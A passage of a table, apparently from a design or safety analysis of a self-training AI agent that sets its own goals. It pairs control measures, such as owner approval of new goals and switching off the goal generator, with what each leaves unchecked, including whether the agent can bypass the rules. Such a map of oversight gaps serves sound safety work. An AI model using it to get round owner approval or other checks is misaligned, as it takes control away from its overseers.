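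| Human examples or reference problems | None of the three: they steer the type of goal | Maximum difficulty | Performance tests only |
| Aspiration set | Expected result of each goal, and so the reason for extra effort | Individual outcomes, unmeasured side effects and changes to the set | Mathematical proof, but no safety test |
| Owner approval for new goals | Set of goals and effort per goal | Whether the agent can bypass the rules | Design only |
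| Generator off after training | Further rise in goals | Learned behaviour and changes in memory | Safety tests of self-training and memory, but not of the switch itself |
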